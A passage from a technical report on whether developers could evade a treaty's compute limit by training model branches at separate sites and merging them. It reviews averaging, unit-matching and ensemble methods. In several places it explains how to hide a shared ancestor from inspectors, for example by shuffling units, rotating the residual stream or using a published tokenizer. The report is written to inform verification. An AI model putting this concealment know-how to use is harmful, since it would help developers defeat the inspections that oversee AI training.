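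SMAT's simulation needs the ancestor's weights throughout, so every site that uses SMAT has to keep a copy of the ancestor alongside its own branch, which would interest an inspector.

### Repeated averaging

Developers can avoid long branches altogether by averaging often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, and it belongs to the family whose costs Rahman simulated. In the version that Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, studied at Google, one round works as follows:

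1. Every site loads the same weights.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data.
3. The sites work out how far each copy has moved and average these changes.
4. They apply the average change to the weights from step 1, together with some momentum from earlier rounds, and send the result to every site for the next round.

This method is plain weight averaging if it omits the momentum and applies the average change at full size. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that momentum greatly improves the model.

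Charles and colleagues trained all their models from random weights, with no seed phase, and averaged every 30 steps. The table compares the final loss with that of ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

| Weights | Tokens | Ordinary training | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 million | 11 billion | 2.653 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 48 billion | 2.326 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
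| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.096 | Not tested |

These losses are much closer to those of joint training than the losses of the one-time averages in MERIT are, and the gap narrows as models grow. The difference comes from the length of the branches. In 30 steps the copies have almost no time to drift apart, even at the start of training, when small differences matter most. Their average then becomes the common ancestor for the next 30 steps, so drift starts again from zero.

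The interval can be longer. Charles and colleagues tried values of H up to 300 and found that the loss rose with the interval, though less so for larger models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which intervals of up to 500 steps reduced quality only slightly. It also estimates that going from one copy to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a third. Even 500 steps is far fewer than the 6,000 that each branch of the largest model ran in the branch-train-merge experiments.

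Frequent merging and a single merge would look different to an inspector. In INTELLECT-1, a public run with 10 billion weights, the sites trained for about 38 minutes and then exchanged data for about 7. This gave them a new common ancestor about 32 times a day, so weights copied from two sites at the same moment would be less than an hour of training apart. It would be obvious that the weights were related, and the regular traffic between the sites would be obvious too. Branches that merge only once don't produce that regular traffic, and their common ancestor may be months old by the time of an inspection.

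Repeated averaging also makes a developer's declaration of starting points less informative. Such a run may start from random weights and create every trained ancestor along the way, in which case the developer can truthfully declare only the random weights.

### The size of the ancestor and the compute it can hide

For branches that merge once, the ancestor's share of the effort determines how much an inspector at one site can miss. Suppose the ancestor takes a share s of the total compute and k equal branches divide the rest. The history of a single branch then contains this share of the total:

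one branch's history = s + (1 − s) ÷ k

With eight branches, the formula gives these values:

| Ancestor's share of the total | Share visible in one branch's history | Total compared with that history |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 4.7 times |
| 20% | 30% | 3.3 times |
| 40% | 48% | 2.1 times |
| 60% | 65% | 1.5 times |
| 70% | 74% | 1.4 times |

The developer in the example with a 100-unit limit is in the 20% row. If real language models need the 60 to 70% that worked best for Li and colleagues, a developer can hide much less by splitting than that example suggests. Adding sites would hardly help, because with a 60% ancestor the total can't exceed 1.7 times the history of one branch, however many branches there are.

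The image classifiers point the other way. With a split as early as ResNet-50's, the total training would be 6.6 times the amount visible in any one of eight branches. The language experiments are closer to the case that matters, but they show which split point works best for averaging, and an evader may accept a worse result to split earlier. On unfamiliar text, the larger of the two language models also needed a shorter seed phase. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern held, large models could split considerably earlier than 60%.

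A large ancestor would be hard to train in secret. For an effort just above the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, an ancestor that used 60% of the compute would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 14 months on a single unregistered cluster of 16 H100s. The developer would need a bigger cluster for this phase, or several small sites that average their weights repeatedly and later train separately. Using a published model would avoid the problem, since somebody else has already trained it. Choi and Kim, Kozodoi and colleagues, and Gu and colleagues all used published models as ancestors.

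Nobody has published a test of one-time averaging at the scale of the leading models. The seed-phase experiments with averaged language models used models of at most 350 million weights. In Ant's larger experiment, each branch took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, counting only the weights active for each token. Five such branches add up to less than a hundredth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Repeated averaging has been used at larger scales, but at the end of 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models.

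A government laboratory could afford to run the missing experiment, which would repeat the seed-phase comparison with 7 billion weights and 140 billion tokens. Each length of seed phase tested would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The results would show whether the fraction of training that must be shared keeps falling as models grow, and so how far an inspector can rely on the history of a single branch.

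## Matching hidden units between independently trained models

If a developer could average models that have no common ancestor, each site could start from its own random weights. In the example with eight sites, an inspector who reconstructed one site's history would then see only an eighth of the total training. The obvious way to try to average such models is to reorder their hidden units to match first, as with the two swapped units above.

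### How many orders a network has

A layer with h hidden units has h! (h factorial) possible orders, which is h × (h − 1) × … × 1. To reorder a layer without changing what the network computes, a developer moves each unit along with its incoming weights, then rearranges the next layer's weights to match. Let W₁ be the weights into the layer, with one row per unit, b₁ the constants added to each unit's input, and W₂ the weights out of the layer. The rewritten network has these weights:

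new W₁ = P·W₁, new b₁ = P·b₁, new W₂ = W₂·Pᵀ

P is a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros except for a single 1 in each row and column. Multiplying by P shuffles the units, and Pᵀ reverses the shuffle. The outputs stay the same because every unit in the layer applies the same function to its own input, so a unit's position in the layer doesn't matter.

The number of ways to order a network's hidden units is the product of the numbers for each layer. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate in *Git Re-Basin* that a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings, and that the image classifier ResNet-50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹.

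A developer can hide a shared ancestor by shuffling a branch's hidden units. This takes almost no compute and leaves the branch's behaviour unchanged, but its weights no longer line up with the ancestor's. An ancestry test therefore has to undo the shuffle or use measurements that don't depend on the units' order.

### The conjecture that all valleys are copies of one

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that the order of the units accounts for nearly all of the barrier between trained networks. If the networks have enough units in each layer, most training runs should end in solutions that become linearly connected once their units are suitably reordered.

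This could not be tested directly, because trying every order of the hidden units is feasible only for a single hidden layer of up to about 16 units. Sixteen units already have 20 trillion orders. A randomised search removed the barrier in some shallow networks but made no progress on deep ones.

Entezari and colleagues therefore looked for indirect evidence. They took one trained network, shuffled its units at random many times, and measured the barriers between the shuffled copies. The conjecture is true of these copies by construction, since reversing the shuffles makes them identical. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers between shuffled copies were very similar to those between separately trained networks, and they changed in the same way with width and depth. Ainsworth and colleagues objected that these results would also appear if separately trained networks lay in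 low-loss regions that no reordering could connect. Direct evidence requires finding a reordering that removes the barrier between separately trained networks.

The 2021 paper also contains a proof, but only for untrained networks with one hidden layer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its bound on the error from averaging shrinks as h^(−1/(2d + 4)), where h is the layer's width and d is the number of inputs. Even with two inputs, halving the bound requires a layer 256 times as wide, so the theorem gives little information about practical networks.

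### Weight matching

Ainsworth and colleagues developed a fast method of finding a good order from the weights alone. It leaves model A as it is and reorders model B:

1. Choose one hidden layer and keep the order of all the other layers fixed.
2. Score every pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B. The score is the sum of the products of their corresponding incoming weights, plus the same sum for their outgoing weights. Units with similar weights score highly.
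3. Find the one-to-one pairing of all the units with the highest total score, and put B's units in that order.
4. Do the same for the next layer, and keep cycling through the layers until no order changes.

Step 3 is a linear assignment problem, the same problem as assigning workers to jobs. Choosing the best single pair first can give a poor result, as in this example with invented scores:

| | Unit 1 of B | Unit 2 of B |
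|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 of A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unit 2 of A | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Taking the 0.9 pair first leaves only the 0.1 pair, for a total of 1.0. The other pairing gives 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Standard algorithms find the best pairing quickly, even for large layers.

The cycling is necessary because the scores in one layer depend on the order of the units in the neighboring layers. Finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. The cycle always stops, usually within seconds or a few minutes, but it may stop at a good order rather than the best one. The order with the highest total score also puts B's weights as close as possible to A's, because reordering doesn't change the size of the weights.

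In activation matching, the developer instead runs both models on the same examples, records each unit's outputs (its activations), and pairs the units whose activations are most alike. Each layer is then a separate assignment problem that can be solved exactly, but the method needs suitable data. Ainsworth and colleagues found that it gave similar results to weight matching, which was orders of magnitude faster. A third method, which searches directly for the unit order that minimizes the averaged model's loss, worked slightly better than the other two but took far more computation.

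### What matching achieved in 2022

On handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier between independently trained networks with three hidden layers. Ainsworth and colleagues also reported the first zero barrier between independently trained ResNets, which they trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Earlier work had achieved this only for simpler networks.

At normal width, ResNet-20 still had a clear barrier after matching. The barrier disappeared only when the layers were 32 times as wide, which means about a thousand times as many weights, since most weights connect one hidden layer to the next. For ResNet-50 on the large photographs of ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

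Ainsworth and colleagues listed other failures, including networks early in training, some networks trained with unsuitable learning rates, and ConvNeXt, a newer image architecture with unusually few interchangeable units. They also constructed two small networks that no reordering of units can connect. Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such pairs, so they don't refute the conjecture, but they show that the success of matching depends on how training behaves as well as on the architecture.

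A failed match proves little either way. Hidden units can be ordered in an enormous number of ways, and the search may have missed a better order, so one failure doesn't show that two models will never average well.

### Why activations shrink in the average

Even well-matched units are only roughly alike, and averaging them weakens their signal. Suppose two matched units have activations that vary equally strongly across inputs, with a correlation of r. The variance of their average is:

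variance of the average = ½ · (1 + r) · variance of one unit

Averaging two units with equal variance and correlation r leaves (1 + r)/2 of that variance, so identical units lose none. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) found in *REPAIR* that matched units typically have a correlation of about 0.4, which leaves 70% of the variance. If every layer lost the same share, only 3% would remain after ten layers. The formula is exact only for the first layer, but in averaged ResNet-50 and VGG networks, the measured variance fell more than tenfold by the last layers. The activations there hardly change from one image to the next, so the network barely distinguishes between images.

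Jordan and colleagues corrected this by recording the mean and spread of each unit's activations in the two original networks, then scaling and shifting the corresponding unit in the averaged network to restore these values. About 5,000 training images are enough for the measurements. The developer can build the corrections into the weights, so the repaired model has the same architecture as the originals.

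The table shows the accuracy of equal averages of matched networks. BatchNorm and LayerNorm are normalisation layers, which keep activations at a steady scale.

| Network | Images | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times as wide, BatchNorm | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times as wide, LayerNorm | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
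| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide | ImageNet | Below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet-18 networks scored 95.5%, so rescaling recovered almost all the accuracy lost by averaging. On ImageNet, the averaged networks remained 20 percentage points below the originals at normal width and 13 points below at double width.

The two ResNet-20 rows explain why earlier studies disagreed about matching. LayerNorm recalculates its scale for every input, which partly offsets the shrinking, but BatchNorm uses a scale stored during training, which is wrong for the averaged model. Ainsworth and colleagues replaced BatchNorm with LayerNorm in their CIFAR-10 networks, so their matches looked much better than those of researchers who used standard ResNets. For ImageNet they kept BatchNorm but recalculated its stored values after averaging, a fix Jordan and colleagues had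 suggested to them.

Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Rethinking Model Re-Basin and Linear Mode Connectivity*, tested the correction's scaling and shifting separately in networks without normalisation layers. Scaling produced nearly all the improvement. For a matched VGG-16 average on CIFAR-10, scaling alone raised accuracy from 14% to 84%, compared with 75% for the full correction, while shifting alone left accuracy at chance level. The best result for the two types of ResNet-20 they tested was only 73%, and they note that matching often needs impractically wide networks.

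### Matched models remain far apart

Weight matching was designed to bring two models close together, but the reduction in distance does not seem to explain why it works. In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) found that matching shortened the distance between two models by only about 7% for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and by 18 to 20% for simpler networks. If closeness were the reason, the standard approximation for the loss near a trained model should have predicted the barriers. For ResNet-20, it predicted a barrier of 7.5, but the actual barrier was 0.17.

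In their explanation, Ito and colleagues break each layer's weights into a list of input patterns, each with an output pattern and a strength. (The patterns are called singular vectors and the strengths singular values.) The strengths were almost identical in ten independently trained networks, but the patterns differed. Weight matching lines up mainly the strongest patterns. Activations inside a trained network lie mostly along these patterns, so the average can work even though the many weak patterns still differ. Those weak patterns account for much of the distance left between the networks after matching. Activation matching appears to work in the same way.

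Matching hidden units can make independently trained models average well without bringing their weights very close together. Close weights are therefore better evidence of a shared ancestor than successful averaging is.

### Averaging more than two models

A developer who wants to average models from eight sites needs to order their hidden units in a way that works for all eight. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the conjecture that reordering hidden units can linearly connect independently trained networks. The weaker version says that every pair of networks has a reordering that connects that pair, while the stronger says that each network has a single reordering that connects it to all the others. Most demonstrations concern pairs, and success with pairs doesn't guarantee that a larger group will average well.

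Ito and colleagues matched two networks separately to a third, then measured the loss barrier between the first two. The barrier was smaller when they used weight matching than when they searched directly for a low-loss average. Weight matching had aligned both networks to the same strong patterns, and so indirectly to each other. The direct search had found orderings of hidden units that suited only the two networks being matched.

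Ainsworth and colleagues extended weight matching to as many as 32 models by repeatedly matching each model to the mean of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this mean is a poor target because it has a high loss before the models are matched. The alternative is to match and average models in pairs, reducing eight models to four, then two, then one. This takes more computation, but every target is either a single model or an average of models that have already been matched.

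### Very wide networks that need no matching

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that sufficiently wide networks can be averaged well without matching their hidden units. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the equal-weight averages were than the original networks.

| Network | Images | Width | Lost without matching | Lost with weight matching |
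|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers | Handwritten digits | 16 times normal | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Three hidden layers | Clothing | 16 times normal | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 16 times normal | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 32 times normal | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The results with matching varied by several points between runs, so the table doesn't establish that matching does harm. It does show that width contributes something beyond more possible orderings of the units, which had been the usual explanation for why wide networks match better. Shuffling the units at random before averaging made little difference.

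In very wide networks, each model relies on a small share of its units, and two independently trained models mostly rely on different ones. One model's activations produce almost no response from the other model's weights, so the average can hold both networks with little interference and behaves like an ensemble of the two. This mechanism is almost the reverse of matching, because it depends on the two models using different units.

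Averaging also halves each network's weights, so the signal halves at every layer and falls to a sixteenth after four layers. This leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged but makes the model's confidence in them far too low, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues had to rescale the final outputs to bring the loss barrier close to zero. BatchNorm with recalculated statistics compensates for this shrinkage inside the network.

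The effect also depends on strong weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training and encourages networks to concentrate their computation in few units. When Ito and colleagues reduced weight decay to a thirtieth of its usual level, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20.

Entezari and colleagues found that, without matching, the barrier first grows with width and then shrinks, peaking at about the size where a network can just fit its training data. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, a theoretical study of two-layer networks by Zhan, Li and Wu, reports a similar pattern, known as double descent, after matching.

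### From small images to large training runs

All of these experiments used image classifiers, mostly on pictures of 28 × 28 or 32 × 32 pixels. The hardest test was ImageNet, where a substantial barrier always remained. Jordan and colleagues suggest that harder tasks need wider networks. A final width of 1,024 units nearly eliminated the barrier on CIFAR-10, but 2,048 was not enough on ImageNet. We can't tell from these figures how wide a language model would have to be.

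Large language models have wider layers than these classifiers, but width alone has not been enough to make averaging work. In the experiments described earlier, averaging separately pre-trained language models produced a model with nearly random benchmark scores. An evader also can't widen a model at will, because a model with a thousand times as many weights needs about a thousand times as much compute per training example. The larger model also needs more memory, which the amended MIRI draft limits.

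An evader also needs the merged model to be better than the models it combines. The most relevant experiment divided CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 training images in 100 classes, between two networks. One received 80% of the images from the first 50 classes and 20% of those from the other 50, and the second network received the remainder. After weight matching, the best average had a lower test loss than either network, but not a higher accuracy. It did worse than both an ensemble of the two and a single network trained on all the images. Jordan and colleagues repeated the experiment with standard ResNets and rescaling, and lowered the best test loss from 1.73 to 1.30. Matching can therefore combine some of what independently trained networks learned, at least on this small scale.

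Matching hidden units would leave few technical traces for an inspector to find. It takes minutes, requires no contact between the sites during training, and removes the need for a common checkpoint. However, every model must have the same architecture, including the number of units in each layer, so the developer has to fix the design in advance. Finding the same unusual layer sizes at two supposedly unrelated sites would be a reason to investigate further, but identical sizes from a popular published design would be very weak evidence of a connection.

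## Matching large transformers beyond permutation

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and reordering hidden units helps them much less than it helps image classifiers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in the billion-weight version of Pythia. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, where several attention heads work in parallel to move information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately with ordinary hidden units.

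Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, tried permutation on five BERT models that used the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) but had different random starting weights and saw their training data in different orders. In the feed-forward parts, reordering works as before. The residual stream is harder to reorder because every layer reads from it and writes to it, so a single order has to suit the whole network. When they reordered only the residual stream, the loss barrier was at least 7.3, compared with 4.95 when they left its order unchanged. Their best method reordered the feed-forward units, the heads and the numbers inside each head, and still left a barrier of 3.71. After matching, the average correlation between paired units was no higher than 0.3, compared with about 0.4 in the image classifiers that Jordan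 and colleagues studied.

### Changes that leave a transformer's outputs intact

A developer can reorder hidden units without changing the network's output, but can't mix them, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit's value separately. Many of a transformer's weight matrices have no such function between them, so a developer can also mix the values passed between those matrices.

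| Part of the transformer | Permitted change | Why the outputs stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | One rotation, the same in every layer | Normalisation depends only on the length of the list, and the layers' weights absorb the rotation |
| Attention heads | Reordering | The layer adds up the heads' results |
| Query and key matrices of one head | Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its transposed inverse | Only the product of the two matters |
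| Value and output matrices of one head | Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse | Only the product of the two matters |
| Gated feed-forward layers | Multiplying one of a unit's two inputs by a number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number | The two changes cancel |

The query and key matrices determine how strongly each token draws on every other token. Let X be the contents of the residual stream, with one row per token, and let W_Q and W_K be the two matrices. Leaving out a constant, the head computes these scores:

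scores = (X·W_Q)·(X·W_K)ᵀ = X·(W_Q·W_Kᵀ)·Xᵀ

Now replace W_Q with W_Q·M and W_K with W_K·(M⁻¹)ᵀ, where M is any invertible matrix:

(W_Q·M)·(W_K·(M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q·M·M⁻¹·W_Kᵀ = W_Q·W_Kᵀ

M has cancelled out. The two heads have different weights but compute exactly the same scores, and a developer who averages them can still end up with a different head. Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, work through the simplest case, in which M just multiplies everything by a number c. The averaged matrices are then ½(1 + c)·W_Q and ½(1 + 1/c)·W_K, so averaging multiplies the scores by this factor:

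factor = (1 + c)·(1 + 1/c) ÷ 4

The factor is 1 if c is 1, about 1.13 if c is 2, and about 3 if c is 10. If c is −1, the factor is zero, and the averaged head treats all tokens alike. The toy network with two swapped units failed in the same way, but no reordering would repair this head.

*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the rotation that brings two heads' weights as close together as possible. A general invertible matrix M allows more freedom than a rotation. In a head that works with 64 numbers, M has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries to choose.

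Most current language models allow far less freedom in the query and key matrices because they record word order with rotary position encoding, which turns each pair of numbers in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. M has to be compatible with all of these turns. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, proved that this leaves only one rotation and one change of scale for each pair, for a total of 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom.

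Rotating the residual stream is the largest single change. A rotation of a list of 2,048 numbers has about 2.1 million degrees of freedom, and reordering the list is a special case. The rotation works directly in models that use RMSNorm, a normalisation layer that divides the list by its typical size. Models with LayerNorm must first be rewritten in an exactly equivalent form.

These changes also give a developer better ways to disguise a branch. Shuffling the hidden units moves the ancestor's weights around but keeps their values, whereas a random rotation of the residual stream alters nearly all the values without changing the model's outputs. An ancestry test can still use some quantities, such as the singular values of W_Q·W_Kᵀ, because changes inside a head don't affect this product and the rotation doesn't affect its singular values.

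### Using the loss to find the right changes

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, added the rotation of the residual stream and a new way of choosing it, which they call learned matching:

1. Leave model A as it is. Make a first alignment of model B by weight matching, extended to cover heads and rotations.
2. Average A and the aligned B, with a random weighting between 40 and 60 per cent.
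3. Measure the loss of this average on a batch of training data.
4. Adjust the alignment slightly to lower that loss, and return to step 2.

The procedure only searches among versions of B that all have the same outputs, without training the weights of A or B in the usual sense.

Learned matching reduced the barrier from 1.69 to zero for small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. When Theus and colleagues allowed only reordering in the residual stream, a barrier of 0.45 remained. For two small language models trained on books, plain averaging gave a barrier of 4.35, weight matching 1.57 and learned matching 0.41. Restricting the residual stream to reordering again removed most of the benefit of learning, leaving a barrier of 1.58. The first alignment in step 1 was also essential. Without it, the vision transformers still had a barrier after 15 passes through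 the data, but with it the barrier disappeared within one or two.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this to much larger models. Their method keeps the order of heads and hidden units that weight matching finds, then learns the rotation and scale of the residual stream and the paired changes inside heads. It learns these for both models at once, sampling averages along the whole line between them. Changing both models makes good changes easier to find, but Li and Shen prove that it adds no new possibilities, because any pair of changes is equivalent to changing one model alone.

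The table compares the barriers on Wikipedia articles between pairs of Pythia models.

| Weights per model | Plain averaging | Weight matching | Learned matching, one model | Learned matching, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

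Weight matching barely helped, and in the two larger models it made the average slightly worse. Almost all the improvement came from using the loss to choose the changes.

A barrier of 0.23 multiplies perplexity by e^0.23, or about 1.26. The two Pythia models, which have a billion weights each, have a perplexity of about 17.7. Their equal average has a perplexity of 22.3 after matching and about 1,760 without it.

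When Li and Shen left out the paired changes to the value and output matrices, the barrier for the 160-million-weight models doubled to 0.37. Leaving out the changes to the query and key matrices made no difference. Tran and colleagues' result may explain this, because Pythia uses rotary position encoding. In a vision transformer without rotary encoding, leaving out the query and key changes raised the barrier from 0.82 to 0.97.

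Tran and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion with their own matching method. They reset part of a trained transformer to new random weights, retrained that part several times and tried to connect the resulting models. This worked when they reset only the first attention layer. When they reset the whole model, they found linearly connected models only on small datasets, and never on ImageNet, Wikipedia text or two other large text collections. However, their method aligns heads and feed-forward units by comparing weights, without using the loss. Weight matching also failed on language models in Li and Shen's experiments, so the two papers are compatible. Tran and colleagues accept that failed matches can't rule out a connection.

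### How independent the pairs were

Li and Shen used public checkpoints, and their larger pairs differ in how much the two models have in common.

| Pair | Training text | Barrier before matching | Barrier after matching | Perplexity compared with the parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | The Pile; the Pile without duplicates | 3.74 | 0.18 | 1.2 times |
| Hugging Face, 1.8 billion weights | FineWeb-Edu; the Pile | 7.50 | 0.55 | 1.7 times |
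| OLMo, 7 billion weights | Apparently the same collection, Dolma | 8.10 | 1.53 | 4.6 times |

The Pythia models come in closely related pairs. One model in each pair trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and the other trained on a version with duplicate documents removed. Both saw about 300 billion tokens, and *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) reports that all Pythia models used the same batch size and number of training steps. *Pythia* (2023) shows that the models trained on the smaller, deduplicated version reached the end of it and began a second pass.

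Li and Shen do not state the random seeds. If the two models in a Pythia pair began from the same random weights, the low barriers might not hold for models that began from different ones. *PolyPythias* (2025) allows a cleaner test at smaller sizes, with ten training runs from different seeds at each of five model sizes, but Li and Shen did not use these runs.

The Hugging Face pair is the best evidence that matching can work on models trained on different data. One model was trained on educational web pages and the other on the Pile, each for 350 billion tokens. After matching, the pair's barrier was about three times that of the largest Pythia pair but far below that of plain averaging.

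The OLMo pair is the exception. These appear to be the two runs that *OLMo* (2024) describes, one on AMD chips and one on Nvidia chips, with slightly different batch sizes and nearly identical test results after two trillion tokens. They seem to have more in common than the Hugging Face pair, yet their matched average had a perplexity of 52, compared with about 11 for the parents. They had trained on roughly seven times as much text as the Pythia models. If longer training makes matching harder, that would reassure inspectors, since leading models train for longer still. But one pair is not enough to separate the effect of training length from that of architecture, and Li and Shen offer no firm explanation.

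### A low barrier is not a gain in ability

Choi and Kim's experiments showed that averaging models with no barrier between them does not always combine what each has learned. A second site is justified only if the average beats the better parent, ideally by as much as doubling the training compute would.

Li and Shen's equal averages are worse than both parents, and the published barriers probably understate how much worse. For Pythia models with a billion weights, an average of 90% of one and 10% of the other has a perplexity of 13, well below the 17.7 of either parent. Mixing in a tenth of a very similar model is unlikely to lower perplexity that much. More likely, the drop comes from learning the weight changes on Wikipedia articles and then measuring perplexity on other Wikipedia articles. The changes can't affect the parents' outputs, but they do affect the averages, which can therefore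 adapt to Wikipedia's style. For this model, the changes have up to 19 million adjustable numbers on each side. The equal average's perplexity is 26% higher than the parents', but 71% higher than that of the 90:10 average.

Tests of other abilities show the damage more clearly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions about everyday physical situations (PIQA) and two sets of science questions (SciQ and ARC-Easy). The last row gives the score expected from guessing.

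| Model | PIQA | SciQ | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.7 |
| Plain average of two such models | 54.4 | 35.5 | 29.1 |
| Average after matching both models | 56.4 | 64.4 | 37.2 |
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 66.4 | 81.5 | 51.9 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The matched average did worse on all three tests than a single Pythia model with 410 million weights. Training that smaller model took only about a fifth of the compute used for the two larger ones, so merging them this way would waste more than four fifths of that compute. Li and Shen used only a few hundred million tokens for matching, none from such tests, and they expect that more would help. Verma and Elbayad had already warned that a merged model's loss is a poor guide to its other abilities.

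Better matching may not be enough, because it works by pairing each feature of one model with a similar feature of the other. If only one model has learned a feature, averaging weakens it, just as it does with branches that learned different things. Theus and colleagues tested only pairs trained on the same task and list different tasks as an open problem. The Hugging Face models were trained on different texts, but Li and Shen report only their perplexity on Wikipedia, which doesn't measure whether the average kept what only one model had learned.

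Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, reorder the hidden units so that the units one model relies on line up with weights close to zero in the other, instead of with similar units. The two computations can then run side by side in one network with little interference, as in the very wide networks that needed no matching. They add the two models' weights because averaging would halve the signal at every layer. The method successfully merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, and two image classifiers that had each learned a different half of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The merged networks' answers were close to those of an ensemble, while weight matching worked poorly in the same cases.

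These merged networks combined skills from models without a trained common ancestor, but they were small and none was a transformer. The method also needs enough spare units to hold both computations, although fewer than in the earlier experiments without matching. Maurya and colleagues face a similar limit when they merge transformers fine-tuned from the same base, because heads that learned different tasks may together need more capacity than one head has. They therefore offer the option of widening the merged heads, but the model then needs more compute to run.

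A damaged average could still be a useful starting point for more training. If a short further run recovered what merging had lost and kept something from both parents, independent sites would become much more attractive to an evader. One could test this by training further from both the matched average and the better parent, with the same additional compute, and comparing the results. Li and Shen did not run this test, which matters more for an agreement on AI than another reduction in the barrier.

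### What a developer still has to plan

Learned matching takes longer than reordering but still needs very little compute. For the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia models, it took about a day on four A6000 workstation chips and used about 160 million tokens. By the usual estimate, that is about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. The developer also needs ordinary text, which anyone can download.

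As with reordering, the models have to be compatible from the start. Li and Shen's method requires the same architecture, dimensions and tokenizer, and *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) notes that most merging methods make similar assumptions. The requirement of equal dimensions may be loosening. Theus and colleagues connected two vision transformers, one with a residual stream twice as wide as the other's, but the loss stayed low only when the average was weighted towards the larger model.

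A shared tokenizer can be much better evidence of planning than shared layer sizes. A tokenizer's vocabulary is a numbered list of tens of thousands of word fragments, which developers usually derive from their own text. Two independent teams would almost never produce the same list in the same order. If inspectors find an identical, unpublished tokenizer at two supposedly unrelated sites, then almost certainly one site got it from the other or both got it from a common source.

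A careful evader can avoid this by using a published tokenizer, which would prove as little as a published architecture. Inspectors should still compare tokenizers and layer sizes across sites, because doing so takes little effort and some evaders will be careless. But these comparisons can't replace the evidence that a shared ancestor would have left in the weights.

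## Combining models without averaging all their weights

Weight averaging fails on independently trained models because it mixes hidden units that don't correspond. Several other methods leave most or all hidden units unchanged, and some work on models that share only a vocabulary.

### Ensembles

An ensemble, as in branch-train-merge, keeps every member model whole and mixes only their next-token probabilities. After each token, the serving software adds it to the text and sends the extended text back to every member.

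The Stanford researchers behind *Pre-training under infinite compute* averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, which amounts to taking a geometric mean. With K members, the combined probability of a token is proportional to:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K)^(1/K)

If two members give a token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the combined model gives it 0.2, before rescaling all the values to add up to 1. The members in these experiments all trained on the same 200 million tokens, several times over, but they started from different random weights and saw the data in different orders.

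| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best single model with 300 million weights | 3.57 |
| Single model of unlimited size (estimate) | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of eight models with 300 million weights each | 3.32 |
| New 300-million-weight model trained on the ensemble's text | 3.36 |

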